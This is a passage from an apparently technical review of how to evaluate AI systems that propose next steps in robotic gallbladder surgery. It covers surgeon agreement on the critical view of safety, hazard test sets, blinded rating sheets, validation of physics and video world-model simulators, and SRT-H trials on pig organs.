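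By majority vote, all three conditions held in about 6% of frames. If two surgeons each answer yes in 6% of frames, with a kappa of 0.38, they agree on 93% of frames, mostly because both answer no. But when one considers the view complete, the other agrees only 42% of the time. The first surgeon would accept a proposal to clip at such a moment, while the second would, more often than not, consider it premature.

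The majority vote also casts doubt on the recordings. Every condition was met at some point in only about 31% of the 201 videos, even counting videos in which the conditions were never all met at the same time. In the rest, the surgeon apparently went on to clip without ever reaching the full view, and a replay test would count "clip" as the right answer.

The condition surgeons disagree about most varies between studies. Corallino, Balla and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures*, list a study in which 12 expert surgeons rated 36 videos. Agreement was lowest on Calot's triangle (76%) and highest on the cystic duct (86%), whereas in Endoscapes the triangle had the highest kappa. Corallino and colleagues give a chance-adjusted range of 41 to 72%, but the original study's abstract gives 0.76 to 0.86 as its chance-adjusted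 measure. The wording of the question and the choice of statistic can evidently change the measured agreement a good deal.

Some datasets can't provide a figure for agreement between raters. For *Cholec80-CVS*, two teams, each with an experienced surgeon and a resident, rated 40 different videos apiece, and the four met only to settle ratings that a team considered unreliable. Dividing the videos takes less of the surgeons' time, but a team's mistake goes unnoticed if the team is confident in its rating.

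Agreement on where to dissect is harder to determine. The GoNoGoNet model colours the image to show a "Go" zone, where dissection is safe, and a "No-Go" zone, where it is dangerous. The Go zone lies near the lower edge of the gallbladder, and the No-Go zone lies deeper, towards the main bile duct and the vessels of the liver. *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy* reports that three surgeons labelled these zones for the model on ten frames from each of 290 videos, and that a fourth reviewed their work.

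A later test compared the model with six other expert surgeons. Corallino and colleagues measured agreement with the F1 score, which is twice the area of overlap divided by the sum of the two areas. It was 58% for the Go zone and 80% for the No-Go zone. The model covered 80% of the area the experts considered dangerous and 52% of the area they considered safe. But the comparison used the panel's combined opinion, so the scores don't measure how much the six surgeons' own drawings overlapped. Part of the model's shortfall on the Go zone may be due to surgeons disagreeing about where its boundary lies.

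### Splitting the judgement into checks

Asking several narrow questions instead of one broad one can make ratings more consistent. You et al. did this with the yes-or-no checks they gave to vision-language models. The score for each condition of the critical view is Σ *w*ⱼ*r*ⱼ, where *r*ⱼ is 1 for a yes and the weights *w*ⱼ, which surgeons helped to choose, add up to 1.

The results also give little support for using such models in place of surgeons as raters. A random ranking of Endoscapes test frames would have a mean average precision of about 23%. When asked directly, the three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) scored 28 to 31% overall and 21 to 24% on the two-structures condition, which is no better than chance for that condition. The checks raised the overall scores to between 34 and 37%, while the best specialised model reported by Murali and colleagues reached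 69.7% on the full test set. All three general models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. A tester should still compare any model with a panel of surgeons before using it as a rater.

*CasCVS-Net* (2026), which presents another specialised model, gives a likely reason why the task is hard. The cystic plate and Calot's triangle appear in only about 40% of the test frames, and object detectors score between 8 and 19 out of 100 on them, compared with over 60 for the gallbladder.

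The checks helped little without worked examples. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1 mini scored 30.5% with the checks and 29.7% without them. With four labelled examples, it scored 36.9% with the checks and 32.2% without. Surgeons using a new rating form would probably benefit from examples too.

The weighted sum is less suitable for a safety decision. In one of You and colleagues' examples, the checks on Calot's triangle scored 0.6, above the threshold of 0.5. The answer was correct in that frame, but checks carrying 40% of the weight had failed. On a form for judging "clip" proposals, one should be rejected if the answer to "are there only two structures?" is no, however many other checks pass.

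### Moments when the right answer is to stop

A random sample of recordings contains few moments when the surgeon should stop, and many studies exclude even those. In Corallino and colleagues' review of 25 studies on models that identify anatomy, several studies excluded operations with severe inflammation, bleeding or hidden landmarks, and others excluded bailout procedures or conversions to open surgery.

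A hazard test set does the reverse, collecting moments because the right task is to stop, reassess or convert to open surgery. *Navigating the Impossible Gallbladder* recommends stopping rules, imaging during the operation and a bailout whenever the surgeon can't proceed safely. For a task generator, that suggests including moments such as these:

- Scar tissue hides the cystic duct, and the recorded surgeon later switched to a bailout.
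- A third structure seems to enter the gallbladder.
- Blood covers Calot's triangle faster than suction clears it.
- Bile appears, and nobody has yet found where it comes from.
- The recorded surgeon is a few seconds away from a known injury.

Each of these needs a similar-looking partner in which carrying on was safe, so that the set also measures needless stops.

In *Use of artificial intelligence for decision-support to avoid high-risk behaviors*, Khalid, Laplante and colleagues (2023) ran GoNoGoNet on 11 videos in which the surgeon injured the bile duct and on 11 operations for inflamed gallbladders that experts considered safe. The share of instrument contacts outside the Go zone was about 34 percentage points higher in the injury videos than in the safe operations. Of the 11 contacts that caused the injuries, four were in the No-Go zone, two were in the Go zone and five were outside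 both.

An alarm for the No-Go zone alone would therefore have covered 4 of the 11 injuries, and with so few cases the true share could be from 11% to 69%. An alarm for everything outside the Go zone would have covered nine, but only because the team had set the threshold for calling an area safe to its maximum. That setting presumably also triggers alarms in safe operations. GoNoGoNet doesn't propose tasks, but a tester could pause the same recordings just before each injury and check whether a generator proposes stopping. No vote is needed because the known injury provides the label.

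A dataset can contain many examples of a hazard but leave few for testing. *Artificial intelligence for phase recognition in complex laparoscopic cholecystectomy* describes a larger collection, in which 13 surgeons labelled videos from several hospitals, including adverse events such as a torn gallbladder or a major bile leak. The training set has 27 videos with a major leak, but the test set of 77 videos has only one. If all 28 were in the test set and a generator proposed the right response in every one, the upper limit on its failure rate for leaks would be about 10%, whereas a correct response in a single video sets almost no limit.

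The same team dropped another 77 videos from its main analysis because two annotators agreed on the phase in fewer than 80% of the frames. Dropping them is reasonable for training a phase recogniser, but it probably removes some of the most confusing operations. For a hazard set, disagreement between annotators is a reason to keep the video and ask more surgeons to judge it.

To get a miss rate per operation, the tester has to multiply the miss rate on a hazard set by how often such hazards occur per operation. The rate on the set alone isn't enough, because the tester chose how many hard moments to include.

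### Adding smoke, blood and lost frames

Testers can also simulate hazards by altering ordinary recordings. In *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology*, Pan (2026) warns that smoke, reflections and blocked views may degrade a model's performance. Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026) also list blood and deformed tissue in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*.

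To measure the effect, the tester copies one moment several times and adds smoke to one copy, blood over the duct to another and an instrument across the view to a third. The patient and the anatomy are the same in all of them, so a change in the proposal comes from the alteration. (Some models give different answers to the same input, so the tester should also run the untouched copy several times.)

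Surgeons need to rate the altered copies again, because the right answer may have changed. "Clip" may be correct in the clear frame but dangerous once blood covers the duct, because the surgeon should clear the view first. If the generator still proposes "clip" when the duct is completely hidden, it is probably following the usual order of the steps, the same fault that black frames expose. A light haze, however, shouldn't change the proposal.

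Lost frames need a separate test. If the video freezes, a generator such as SRT-H, which receives the five most recent frames, could get five copies of the same frame, and a robot shouldn't keep cutting based on a frozen picture. Pan recommends that clinical systems warn when an input is unlike their training data, and that the team fall back on standard care when a system fails. Evaluators can use the altered recordings to test whether the warning appears.

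The set should also contain moments with real smoke and bleeding, because artificial versions don't fully reproduce them. Real blood moves and pools, and the surgeon reacts to it. If the generator performs well on the artificial versions but poorly on the real ones, the artificial results overstate how well it handles smoke and blood.

### A scoring sheet for blinded raters

The sheet below shows one possible form. The weights are illustrative, and a surgical team should settle its own before seeing any results.

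| Mark | Meaning | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | A competent surgeon could reasonably do this now | Clearing the back of Calot's triangle first | 0 |
| Pointless | Costs time but injures nobody | Suction in a dry field, or a needless stop | 1 |
| Dangerous, minor | Could cause harm that the team can repair on the spot | Pulling hard on a thin gallbladder wall | 10 |
| Dangerous, major | Could injure a bile duct or large vessel | "Clip" with a third structure in view | 100 |
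| Missed stop | Carries on when the rater would pause, get help or change the plan | "Continue dissecting" where scar tissue hides the duct | 10 or 100, by the worst likely injury |
| Cannot judge | The video doesn't settle the question | The camera is too close to follow the duct | None, but counted |

Suppose two raters mark a "clip" proposal as acceptable and a third marks it as a major danger. A majority vote gives it a weight of 0, while the average is 33. The average is safer because it preserves the third rater's warning. The tester should also publish the number of proposals in each row, since one major danger and a hundred needless stops can have the same total.

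Raters need enough video to understand the situation. For *Heidelberg colorectal data set for surgical data science*, five surgeons identified the phase at 300 moments. They watched a clip from 30 seconds before each moment to 30 seconds after, and the whole operation if the clip wasn't enough. Raters judging a proposal should see only the video that came before it, because the next 30 seconds would reveal what the recorded surgeon did. The original annotator also rated the Heidelberg moments again, which measures how consistent one person is.

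Raters should write down the task they would choose next before they see the proposal. Corallino and colleagues cite a study by Endo and colleagues in which four beginners and four experts marked landmarks, then saw a model's output and changed 27% of their marks. Endo and colleagues classed 70% of the changes as safer. Even safer changes are a problem in a test, because the rater's opinion is no longer independent of the model.

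The tester can hide the source of each proposal from the raters by using the same short wording throughout and mixing the generator's proposals with the recorded surgeon's actions and another surgeon's suggestions. This also provides a human benchmark. If raters call 4% of the generator's proposals dangerous, that is more worrying when they call 1% of the recorded surgeon's actions dangerous than when they call 5% of them dangerous.

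Serious cases also need deliberate sampling. In *Zero-Shot Classification of Postoperative Complications From Real-World Discharge Letters*, a second surgeon graded 65 cases without seeing the first surgeon's answers. The team chose roughly equal numbers of cases from each grade of severity. A random sample would have contained mostly the common grades. The team then used the agreement between the two surgeons as the standard for judging the models.

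Averaging the ratings of more surgeons also makes them more reliable. If we treat the Endoscapes kappa of 0.38 as the reliability of a single rater, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is 0.38*k* / (1 + 0.38(*k* − 1)), which is 0.65 for three raters and 0.81 for seven. Having seven surgeons rate every proposal would be expensive, so a tester might have three rate them all and four more rate only the proposals to clip or cut.

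### Errors that a panel can share

Adding raters cancels out individual lapses, but it doesn't correct a mistake they all make. *Critical view of safety in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a study from Sichuan, China, found that 85 of 105 surgeons understood the basic idea of the critical view, but only five knew all three conditions without error. In the study's videos, excluding operations that went straight to a bailout, surgeons reached the view in 18 of 99 cases without inflammation and 6 of 61 with it. A panel drawn from such a group could unanimously approve a proposal to clip too early.

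Written criteria and raters from other hospitals make a shared habit easier to notice. *Optimizing Latent Graph Representations of Surgical Scenes for Zero-Shot Domain Transfer* (2024) applied the Endoscapes rating protocol to videos from a hospital in Sichuan. The two-structures condition held in 3.2% of the test frames from Sichuan, compared with 24.0% of those from Strasbourg. Differences in patients or camera work may explain part of the gap, but rating videos from only one of the hospitals could not have revealed it.

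Some mistakes come from how the anatomy looks on screen. Cosma and colleagues cite an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries that identified a visual illusion as the main cause in 97% of them. Raters see the same image as the surgeon who was misled, but they can't feel the tissue, and they may accept the same wrong duct. Unlike the surgeon, they can rewind the video and take their time. Evaluators can measure the panel's error rate if the set includes operations in which an X-ray of the bile ducts, or a later leak, established which duct was which.

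Raters who know they are judging a machine may be too harsh or too kind. Corallino and colleagues list a study by Fujinaga and colleagues in which surgeons, some of them members of the research team, rated a landmark detector's accuracy on the cystic duct at 3.7 out of 4, although its F1 score for that duct was 20%. The rating may still be fair, since the detector's marks at least partly matched the annotations 77% of the time and a rough pointer can be enough for a surgeon. But without blinding, we can't tell how much goodwill affected the rating.

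Even a well-informed, blinded rater has to imagine what would happen next. A surgeon who approves "clip" is probably picturing a clip that closes squarely across the duct. If the executor places it crookedly, that approval doesn't apply to the generator's next proposal, and raters can't judge that proposal from the recording because no frame shows the crooked clip.

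## Testing in simulated operations

In a simulated operation, a generator's proposals affect what happens next. If it proposes "clip" too early, the simulated clip closes and the next image shows the result. Testers can also stage a rare hazard, such as a third tube entering the gallbladder, as often as they like without endangering a patient.

Repeated simulated runs provide less evidence of safety than their number suggests. If a generator completes 3,000 runs without cutting the wrong duct, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 0.1% on its failure rate in the simulator. But runs that start from the same image test only one patient's anatomy, as frames from a single video do. Even with varied anatomy, that limit applies to patients only if the simulated tissue behaves like real tissue.

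### Physics simulators

A physics simulator uses equations to calculate how objects move and touch. Developers build geometric models of the organs and instruments and specify properties such as stiffness. *ORBIT-Surgical* (2024) models soft bodies with the finite element method, which divides them into small pieces and calculates the forces between neighbouring pieces. One version of SurRoL, another simulator for surgical robots, represents soft tissue as moving particles. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* points out that such simulators need explicit material properties, which makes them hard to adapt to varied tissue. A gallbladder scarred by repeated inflammation would need different values from a healthy one, and developers would have to measure or guess them.

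*SurgicAI* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is a stitching simulator that tests the choice of task. A high-level policy chooses among five subtasks: grasping the needle, placing its tip at the entry hole, inserting it, passing it to the other arm and pulling it out. A separate low-level policy carries out each subtask and then returns control. The two levels together completed the whole sequence in 52% of 100 runs, compared with 15% for a single policy trained to do everything.

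Tested separately, the five low-level policies succeeded 96%, 97%, 91%, 98% and 100% of the time. If their failures were independent and the high-level policy always chose correctly, the full sequence would succeed 83% of the time. The actual rate was lower, which could be due to wrong choices by the high-level policy or to subtasks that ended in positions the next policy couldn't handle. Wu and colleagues don't report how often the high-level policy chose wrongly, so readers can't tell how much each cause contributed.

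The choice was also easy, since the correct order never changes and the simulator gave the policies the exact positions of the needle and holes. When the team trained low-level policies on camera images instead, using imitation alone, the best success rate for grasping was 35%. A gallbladder simulator that gave a generator the exact position of the cystic duct would hide the most important error, misreading the anatomy.

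*SurgVLA-Bench* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2026) used SurRoL to test four models that turn an image and a written instruction into robot movements. Each model attempted eight tasks 50 times. In one task, the robot had to clip a designated segment of a vessel with other candidate segments in view. The OpenVLA model succeeded in 72% of attempts and the other three in 6 to 14%. In another task, the robot had to stop bleeding by picking up gauze and placing it on the bleeding point. No model succeeded in more than 2% of attempts.

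SurRoL's physics engine handles contact between rigid objects better than contact with soft ones, so Sun and colleagues replaced contact physics in grasping with a rule that attaches the object to the gripper once their positions and movements meet set conditions. They based the conditions on observations of real robots, but such a rule can't show tissue slipping or tearing unless somebody adds those outcomes. The benchmark hasn't yet been validated on real surgical data, so the 72% for clipping can be used to compare models but not to estimate how a real robot would perform.

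### A simulator learned from video

A world model learns how tissue moves from recordings, so nobody has to specify its stiffness. The one in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* started as a general video model from NVIDIA. The team then trained it on video from the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of the surgical robot, paired with records of the arms' movements. A simulated run works as follows:

1. The tester supplies the first camera image from a real run.
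2. The policy looks at the image and outputs a series of arm movements.
3. The world model takes the first 12 movements, which cover 1.2 seconds, and generates 12 frames showing their effect.
4. The last generated frame becomes the policy's next image, and the loop repeats until it reaches a step limit.
5. A second model, the classifier, watches the finished video in short overlapping pieces. It looks for success and for physical anomalies, such as a gripper passing through an object.

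A run counts as a success only if the classifier's success label appears before any anomaly label. The classifier has no label for injury, so a robot that tore the tissue and then finished the task could still count as a success.

The team checked the simulator on four stitching tasks with a needle and a silicone pad. They tested three robot models, each at half and full training, and ran these six policies ten times per task on the real robot. They then ran the same policies in the simulator from the same first images, with three random variations of each run. This gave 24 pairs of real and simulated success rates.

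### Correct rankings with wrong failure rates

Several measures compare such pairs. If *S*ᵢ is a policy's success rate in the simulator and *R*ᵢ is its rate on the real robot, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(*S*ᵢ − *S̄*)(*R*ᵢ − *R̄*) / √(Σ(*S*ᵢ − *S̄*)² × Σ(*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)²)

where *S̄* and *R̄* are the averages. It equals 1 when the pairs lie exactly on a rising straight line, whatever the line's slope or height.

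Mean maximum rank violation measures errors in ranking. For each policy, the tester finds the others that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it and records the largest difference in real success rate between the policy and any of them. A policy that the simulator ranks correctly against all the others gets zero. The measure is the average of these values across all policies. Mean bias is the average of *S*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ.

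In this invented example, a simulator gets the ranking right but the failure rates badly wrong:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Real failure | Simulated failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 98% | 10% | 2% |
| B | 70% | 90% | 30% | 10% |
| C | 50% | 82% | 50% | 18% |

The correlation is 1 and the rank violation is 0, so a developer could safely use this simulator to choose policy A. But policy A actually fails five times as often as the simulator predicts, and only the mean bias, 20 percentage points, shows the problem. If the simulator had swapped the scores of A and B, those two policies would each have a rank violation of 0.20 and C would have none, for a mean of 0.13.

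*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* reports a correlation of 0.718 across the 24 pairs when people judged the simulated videos and 0.756 when the classifier did. The mean rank violation was 0.129 with human judges and 0.096 with the classifier. Part of the disagreement probably comes from chance variation in the real trials. A policy with a true success rate of 50% will succeed at most 3 times or at least 7 times in about a third of ten-trial tests.

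The simulator overestimated real success rates by an average of 14 percentage points with human judges and 15 points with the classifier. It sometimes showed a needle snapping into a misaligned gripper. The opposite error, a needle dropping out of a good grasp, was less common.

### Training without failures

The first versions of the simulator were trained only on successful runs and often generated false successes, so the team recorded some failures and added them to the training data. They then compared a version trained with failures to one trained without them.

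| Training data | Average correlation per task | Mean rank violation | Mean bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| With failures | 0.71 | 0.129 | +14.0 points |
| Without failures | 0.62 | 0.146 | +32.5 points |

Removing the failures hardly changed the ranking but more than doubled the bias. With a bias of 32.5 percentage points, a policy that fails in half of its runs would appear to fail in only 17.5% of them.

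The gallbladder version of the simulator was trained on 16,506 recordings on pig tissue, none of which shows a task ending in failure. All are successes or recoveries from a bad position. The recoveries probably help, since they show the robot missing a grasp and trying again. The team didn't repeat the comparison on gallbladders, so the size of the bias there is unknown.

A small test used the version of SRT-H without wrist cameras, because the simulator generates only the endoscope view. SRT-H attempted three tasks (placing the first clip, placing the third clip and cutting the cystic duct) three times each. Two people judged three simulated variations of each attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if more than half of the six judgements were positive. SRT-H succeeded in 8 of 9 simulated attempts, compared with 7 of 9 on the real robot.

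Of 9 attempts each, 8 succeeded in the simulator and 7 on the real robot, but these similar totals are weak evidence that the simulator is accurate. With only 9 attempts, 8 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 52% to nearly 100%, and 7 with a rate from 40% to 97%. The simulator also did not reproduce at least one of the robot's two failures, since the robot failed once when placing the third clip and all three simulated attempts at that step succeeded.

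The paper's table lists the one simulated failure under the cutting task. The text attributes it to the third clip but describes scissors, so the table is probably right. In the generated videos, the scissors missed the duct or cut the wrong tube. The success rate counts either error as one failure. A safety test should report them separately because cutting the wrong tube is far more dangerous.

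### Faster and broader world models

*NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams* (Gamazo Tejero, Zbinden and colleagues, August 2026) describes a world model fast enough to use live. It is a copy of a slower model, trained to generate each batch of frames in two processing steps instead of 35. It generates about 160 frames per second on one graphics card, and a person can control it from a keyboard, a headset or a surgical robot's console. A tester could use such a system to measure interception by showing surgeons dangerous proposals during a simulated operation and counting how many they reject.

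The speed reduces accuracy. Gamazo Tejero and colleagues tested six policies, again half-trained and fully trained versions of three models, on the same four stitching tasks. The pooled correlation with results on the real robot was 0.696. The mean rank violation was 0.23, which means that the worst ranking error affecting each policy involved, on average, a difference of 23 percentage points on the real robot.

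The pooled correlation also combines tasks with very different results. The correlation was 0.77 for pushing the needle through the pad and 0.67 for picking it up, but −0.39 for passing it between the arms and −0.24 for tying a knot. Each figure comes from only six policies, and a correlation from six points must be stronger than 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant, so all four may be due to chance. The pooled correlation can be high just because some tasks are harder than others both in the simulator and on the robot, which doesn't help a developer choose between two policies for the same task.

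The fast model sometimes draws the thread wrongly where it crosses itself, which plausibly explains the knot-tying result. Gamazo Tejero and colleagues conclude that their system can't yet replace the slower simulator for fine two-handed work. The same weakness could matter in gallbladder removal, where the cystic duct and artery are also thin, lie close together and overlap on screen.

The fast simulator also underestimated success rates, by 12 points on average, whereas *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* overestimated them on the same tasks. Testers therefore can't apply a standard correction to simulated failure rates and have to measure each simulator's bias.

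The fast model was built from a broader simulator described in *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The team trained that simulator on recordings from nine robot platforms, drawn from a collection of 780 hours of video and movement data that includes 172 hours of gallbladder removal. To test it, they fed it the movements from recordings not used in training and compared 72 generated frames with the real ones. The match was worse for tissue than for benchtop scenes.

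Nelson and colleagues compared the frames pixel by pixel, which is a poor way to detect surgical errors. In an image of 512 by 288 pixels, a clip 20 pixels long and 5 wide covers less than 0.1% of the picture, so moving it to the wrong duct would barely change the score. They acknowledge that evaluating surgical world models is an open problem.

Their test also used only movements that operators had made. A bad proposal leads to different movements, and the simulator has to predict their effects too. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* tried some hand-made movements outside the training data on simulated gallbladders, but it shows only the generated images, with no real runs for comparison. As with off-policy evaluation, the evidence is weakest for the actions that testers most need to check.

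### Testing the generator with its executor

Most of these experiments test motion. The tester gives the robot a task, such as placing the first clip, and measures whether it succeeds. Such a test can show that the clip closes around the duct, but not whether the generator would have waited for the critical view of safety. SurgicAI is the exception, but its task order is fixed.

Research on household robots provides a better design. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RoboHiMan*, tested planners and executors separately and then together, on simulated jobs such as taking a box out of a drawer and putting it in a cupboard. These are their results for multi-step jobs, after training on the largest dataset:

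| Test | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner on recorded frames | Correct subtasks | 30.5% |
| Executor with a rule-based planner | Completed jobs | 39.5% |
| Same executor with the learned planner | Completed jobs | 1.3% |

The rule-based planner follows an annotated list of subtasks and moves to the next one when the gripper's contact with an object changes. Its result mostly measures the executor, and the drop from 39.5% to 1.3% shows how much performance is lost by using the learned planner instead.

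Multiplying the success rates of successive steps can produce a drop this large. If a job needs three correct decisions in a row, and each is right 30.5% of the time, all three are right in 2.8% of jobs. Multiplying by the executor's 39.5% gives 1.1%. This is only a rough check, because real jobs need different numbers of decisions and the errors aren't independent. Chen and colleagues also found that a planner trained on less data got 18.1% of recorded subtasks right and completed no jobs. A 12-point improvement on recordings therefore raised closed-loop completion by only 1.3 points.

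In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied a system in which a planner directs a robot, varying one part at a time on simulated tabletop tasks. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, small and large Gemini 2.5 planners performed about equally well, even though the largest scores higher on standard benchmarks. They conclude that those benchmarks may not predict how well a planner will direct a robot. This adds to the doubts about choosing a surgical task generator by its score on recorded frames.

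The rule for returning control to the planner mattered more. Using a model to detect when a subtask was complete worked better than asking the planner to estimate the subtask's duration in advance. When control returned on a fixed timer, long intervals made multi-step tasks run out of time, and the team recommends intervals of four to eight seconds. Their best combination of planner settings completed 67% of long tasks, compared with 41% for a basic combination using the same executor. Some of that gain came from information that only a simulator can supply, such as exactly which objects are touching.

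Executors also differ in how well they follow instructions. When the team retrained one on a single instruction, the whole system's success rate fell from 73% to 32%. Sun and colleagues found a similar weakness in their surgical benchmark, where one model got worse at grasping gauze when they changed "pick up" to "lift". A generator can therefore choose the right surgical task and still fail because of how it words the instruction. A hospital that replaces or retrains the executor should repeat the closed-loop tests, even if the generator hasn't changed.

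For surgery, a tester could run the generator alone on recordings, the executor with a surgeon choosing the tasks, and then both together. A fourth test would pair the generator with a nearly perfect simulated executor. Hu and colleagues built one from a script that reads exact positions from the simulator and does nothing if it can't parse the command. If this pairing still cuts the wrong duct, the generator is at fault.

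Hu and colleagues treat delay as unimportant, and their scenes stay still while the planner computes. In surgery, delay can be dangerous. If a generator takes five seconds to propose suction, a simulator that pauses for those seconds will leave out the blood that would have collected.

### Judging whether a simulator is credible

Engineers have a standard procedure for deciding how far to trust a medical simulation. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published it in 2018 as V&V 40 (verification and validation), and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance based on similar ideas in 2023. The developer first states the question and the context of use, which is how the simulation will help answer that question. The required level of evidence depends on how much the decision relies on the simulation and how much harm a wrong decision could do.

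The developer then provides three kinds of evidence. Verification shows that the software solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its predictions with real measurements. An applicability assessment evaluates whether those measurements come from conditions similar to those in which people will rely on the simulation.

A team might use *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* to decide which of six stitching policies to try first on a real silicone pad. The published correlation and rank violation are directly relevant to that decision, and a wrong choice wastes an afternoon. If the same team used the gallbladder version to justify skipping animal tests, a wrong decision could injure a patient, and the only validation would be nine attempts on pig tissue. The simulator is also biased, and more simulated runs would not reduce the bias. An error of 14 percentage points is about 60 times the 0.23% injury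 rate of the Medicare laparoscopic patients, so a simulator with an error that large can't show whether a generator is as safe as surgeons.

The FDA guidance covers models built on physics or other known mechanisms but not purely data-driven ones, so it fits a physics simulator of tissue more easily than a world model. The questions in the guidance still apply to a world model, but verification is harder because the developer has no equations of tissue behaviour to check the software against.

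None of these studies validated a simulated injury. To check whether a simulator correctly shows what happens after a robot cuts the common bile duct, a team would need recordings of real cases that include the robot's arm movements. Khalid and colleagues' 11 injury videos wouldn't be enough, because a world model of this kind needs the instrument movements as well as the images. Some harm also appears too late for any of these simulators to show. A simulated gallbladder task in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* stops after 500 steps, while a bile leak may take days to cause symptoms.

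A team could fill part of this gap by deliberately making mistakes on pig organs. Operators could clip the wrong tube, close a clip over a fold of fat or cut on the wrong side of a clip, while the robot records every movement. If the team left some of these recordings out of the training data, it could check whether the simulator predicts the same damage. The recordings would show where the clips and cuts were, but they couldn't validate simulated bleeding, because an organ removed from the body has no circulation.

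## Experiments on tissue and live animals

When a robot carries out a proposal on a real organ, researchers can observe how the tissue responds instead of guessing. In the best-documented experiment of this kind, SRT-H clipped and cut eight pig gallbladders that were not in its training data. It finished all eight, after people had done a good deal of preparation.

### How people prepared the organs and the robot

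*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the recordings behind SRT-H and gives a fuller count than earlier accounts. The recordings consist of 13,188 normal demonstrations and about 5,155 recoveries from mistakes, made on 34 pig organs and lasting about 20 hours in total. Two research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, controlled the robot. Neither was a clinician, and one made 94% of the demonstrations.

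The recordings divide the work into 17 tasks: one grasp, six clips, two cuts and eight returns to a home position. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, places three clips on the left tube and cuts it, then does the same on the right tube. It returns to the home position after every clip and cut.

To get many demonstrations from each organ, the assistants repeated each task with clips that didn't latch and scissors they didn't fully close. They made a real cut only in the last repetition, and the team edited the other recordings so that the scissors appear to close. The 34 organs therefore provided at most 68 real cuts.

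Before recording, people dissected each organ until it showed the critical view of safety. They excluded about 10% of the organs for abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the cystic duct. A clamp on the end of the duct kept bile from running out, and a third robot arm held the organ still. Hansen and colleagues describe this preparation for the training organs and don't say whether the team screened the eight test organs the same way. But SRT-H's instructions refer to a left and a right tube, so somebody must have prepared the test organs so that both tubes were visible.

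During the operations, people loaded the clips and changed the tools. The task sequence implies six clips and three changes between the clip applier and the scissors. Each pause for this work gives a person a chance to notice a mistake. The mounted tool also limits the effect of a wrong proposal, because the robot can't cut a duct with a clip applier.

### Eight operations and 136 tasks

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on all eight organs and corrected its own mistakes. The upper limit on its failure rate depends on what the tester counts.

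| Counted | Number without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 8 | 31% |
| All tasks | 136 | 2.2% |
| Clips and cuts | 64 | 4.6% |
| Cuts | 16 | 17% |

The 2.2% and 31% figures come from the same evidence, counted by task and by operation, so the lower figure doesn't show that the system is safer. If an operation has 17 independent tasks and each fails 2.2% of the time, 31% of operations fail. Tasks on the same organ aren't fully independent, and 64 of the 136 tasks are returns to the home position, which are much less likely to injure anyone. The 16 cuts matter most for bile duct injury, and only eight of them were on the duct.

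The team also compared SRT-H with an expert surgeon. They modified the instruments so that they wouldn't clip or cut anything, which let both work on the same organs. SRT-H moved its instruments less and with smoother motions, but took nearly 41% longer. Because the comparison measures only speed and economy of movement, it can't show which is less likely to injure a patient.

### How a model can be wrong 3% of the time and still finish

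*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the high-level policy was 97% accurate for the next task, 95% for the correction flag and 70% for the corrective instruction. It lists these accuracies with the results on the eight organs but doesn't specify which data they come from. Calculating them required a correct label for every output. The training recordings have such labels because the assistants recorded each task separately, but a live run has none unless somebody adds them later. The team therefore probably calculated the accuracies by replaying recordings kept out of training.

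The task generator produces an output every three seconds, or 100 in five minutes of operating. If it was as accurate in these experiments as on recorded procedures, about three of those 100 outputs named the wrong task and five had the wrong flag, but no operation failed.

Some of the tasks counted as wrong may only have been late. The robot changes task 16 times in each operation. If three of those changes each came one output late, that would explain all three mismatches and add up to a delay of nine seconds.

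Other errors are harmless because the robot can undo them. A wrong corrective instruction moves the gripper slightly in the wrong direction, and three seconds later the policy issues a new instruction based on new images. If errors are independent, then at 70% accuracy the chance of two wrong corrections in a row is 9%, and of three in a row about 3%.

In the video on the *SRT-H* project page, the executor moved the open clip applier towards both tubes, and the task generator redirected it to just one. The generator could correct this error because the clip hadn't closed yet, whereas moving the arm would not have removed a latched clip.

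A wrong cut can't be undone. The scissors can close in less than three seconds, so the model's next output may come after the tube has been divided. The clean record on eight organs doesn't show that the model is more reliable at cuts than elsewhere. If a single output decided each cut and was wrong 3% of the time, all 16 cuts would still be based on correct outputs in 61% of such experiments. At that rate, about one operation in 17 would have a wrong output at a cut. Some of these errors would be harmless, such as "go back to the home position", but others could injure a patient.

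A developer could require two "cut" outputs in a row before the scissors close. If errors were independent, this would reduce a 3% error rate to 0.09% and add three seconds. But it would do little to prevent errors caused by misidentified anatomy, because the model would probably make the same mistake on the second image.

### Removing parts of the system

The SRT-H team also tested four reduced versions of the system: one without corrective instructions, one without wrist cameras, one with a single model instead of the two-level design, and one without DAgger, the extra training on situations that the model's own actions had led to. The team compared success, duration and recovery from mistakes.

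The version without DAgger is the most relevant to replay. It still learned from the staged recoveries, but those start from mistakes a person thought of. If it does worse than the full system by more than chance would explain, the recordings lacked situations the robot gets itself into. To address this problem when collecting stitching data for *SutureBot*, Haworth, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran an early model, noted where it commonly failed, and recorded 454 recoveries from such failures.

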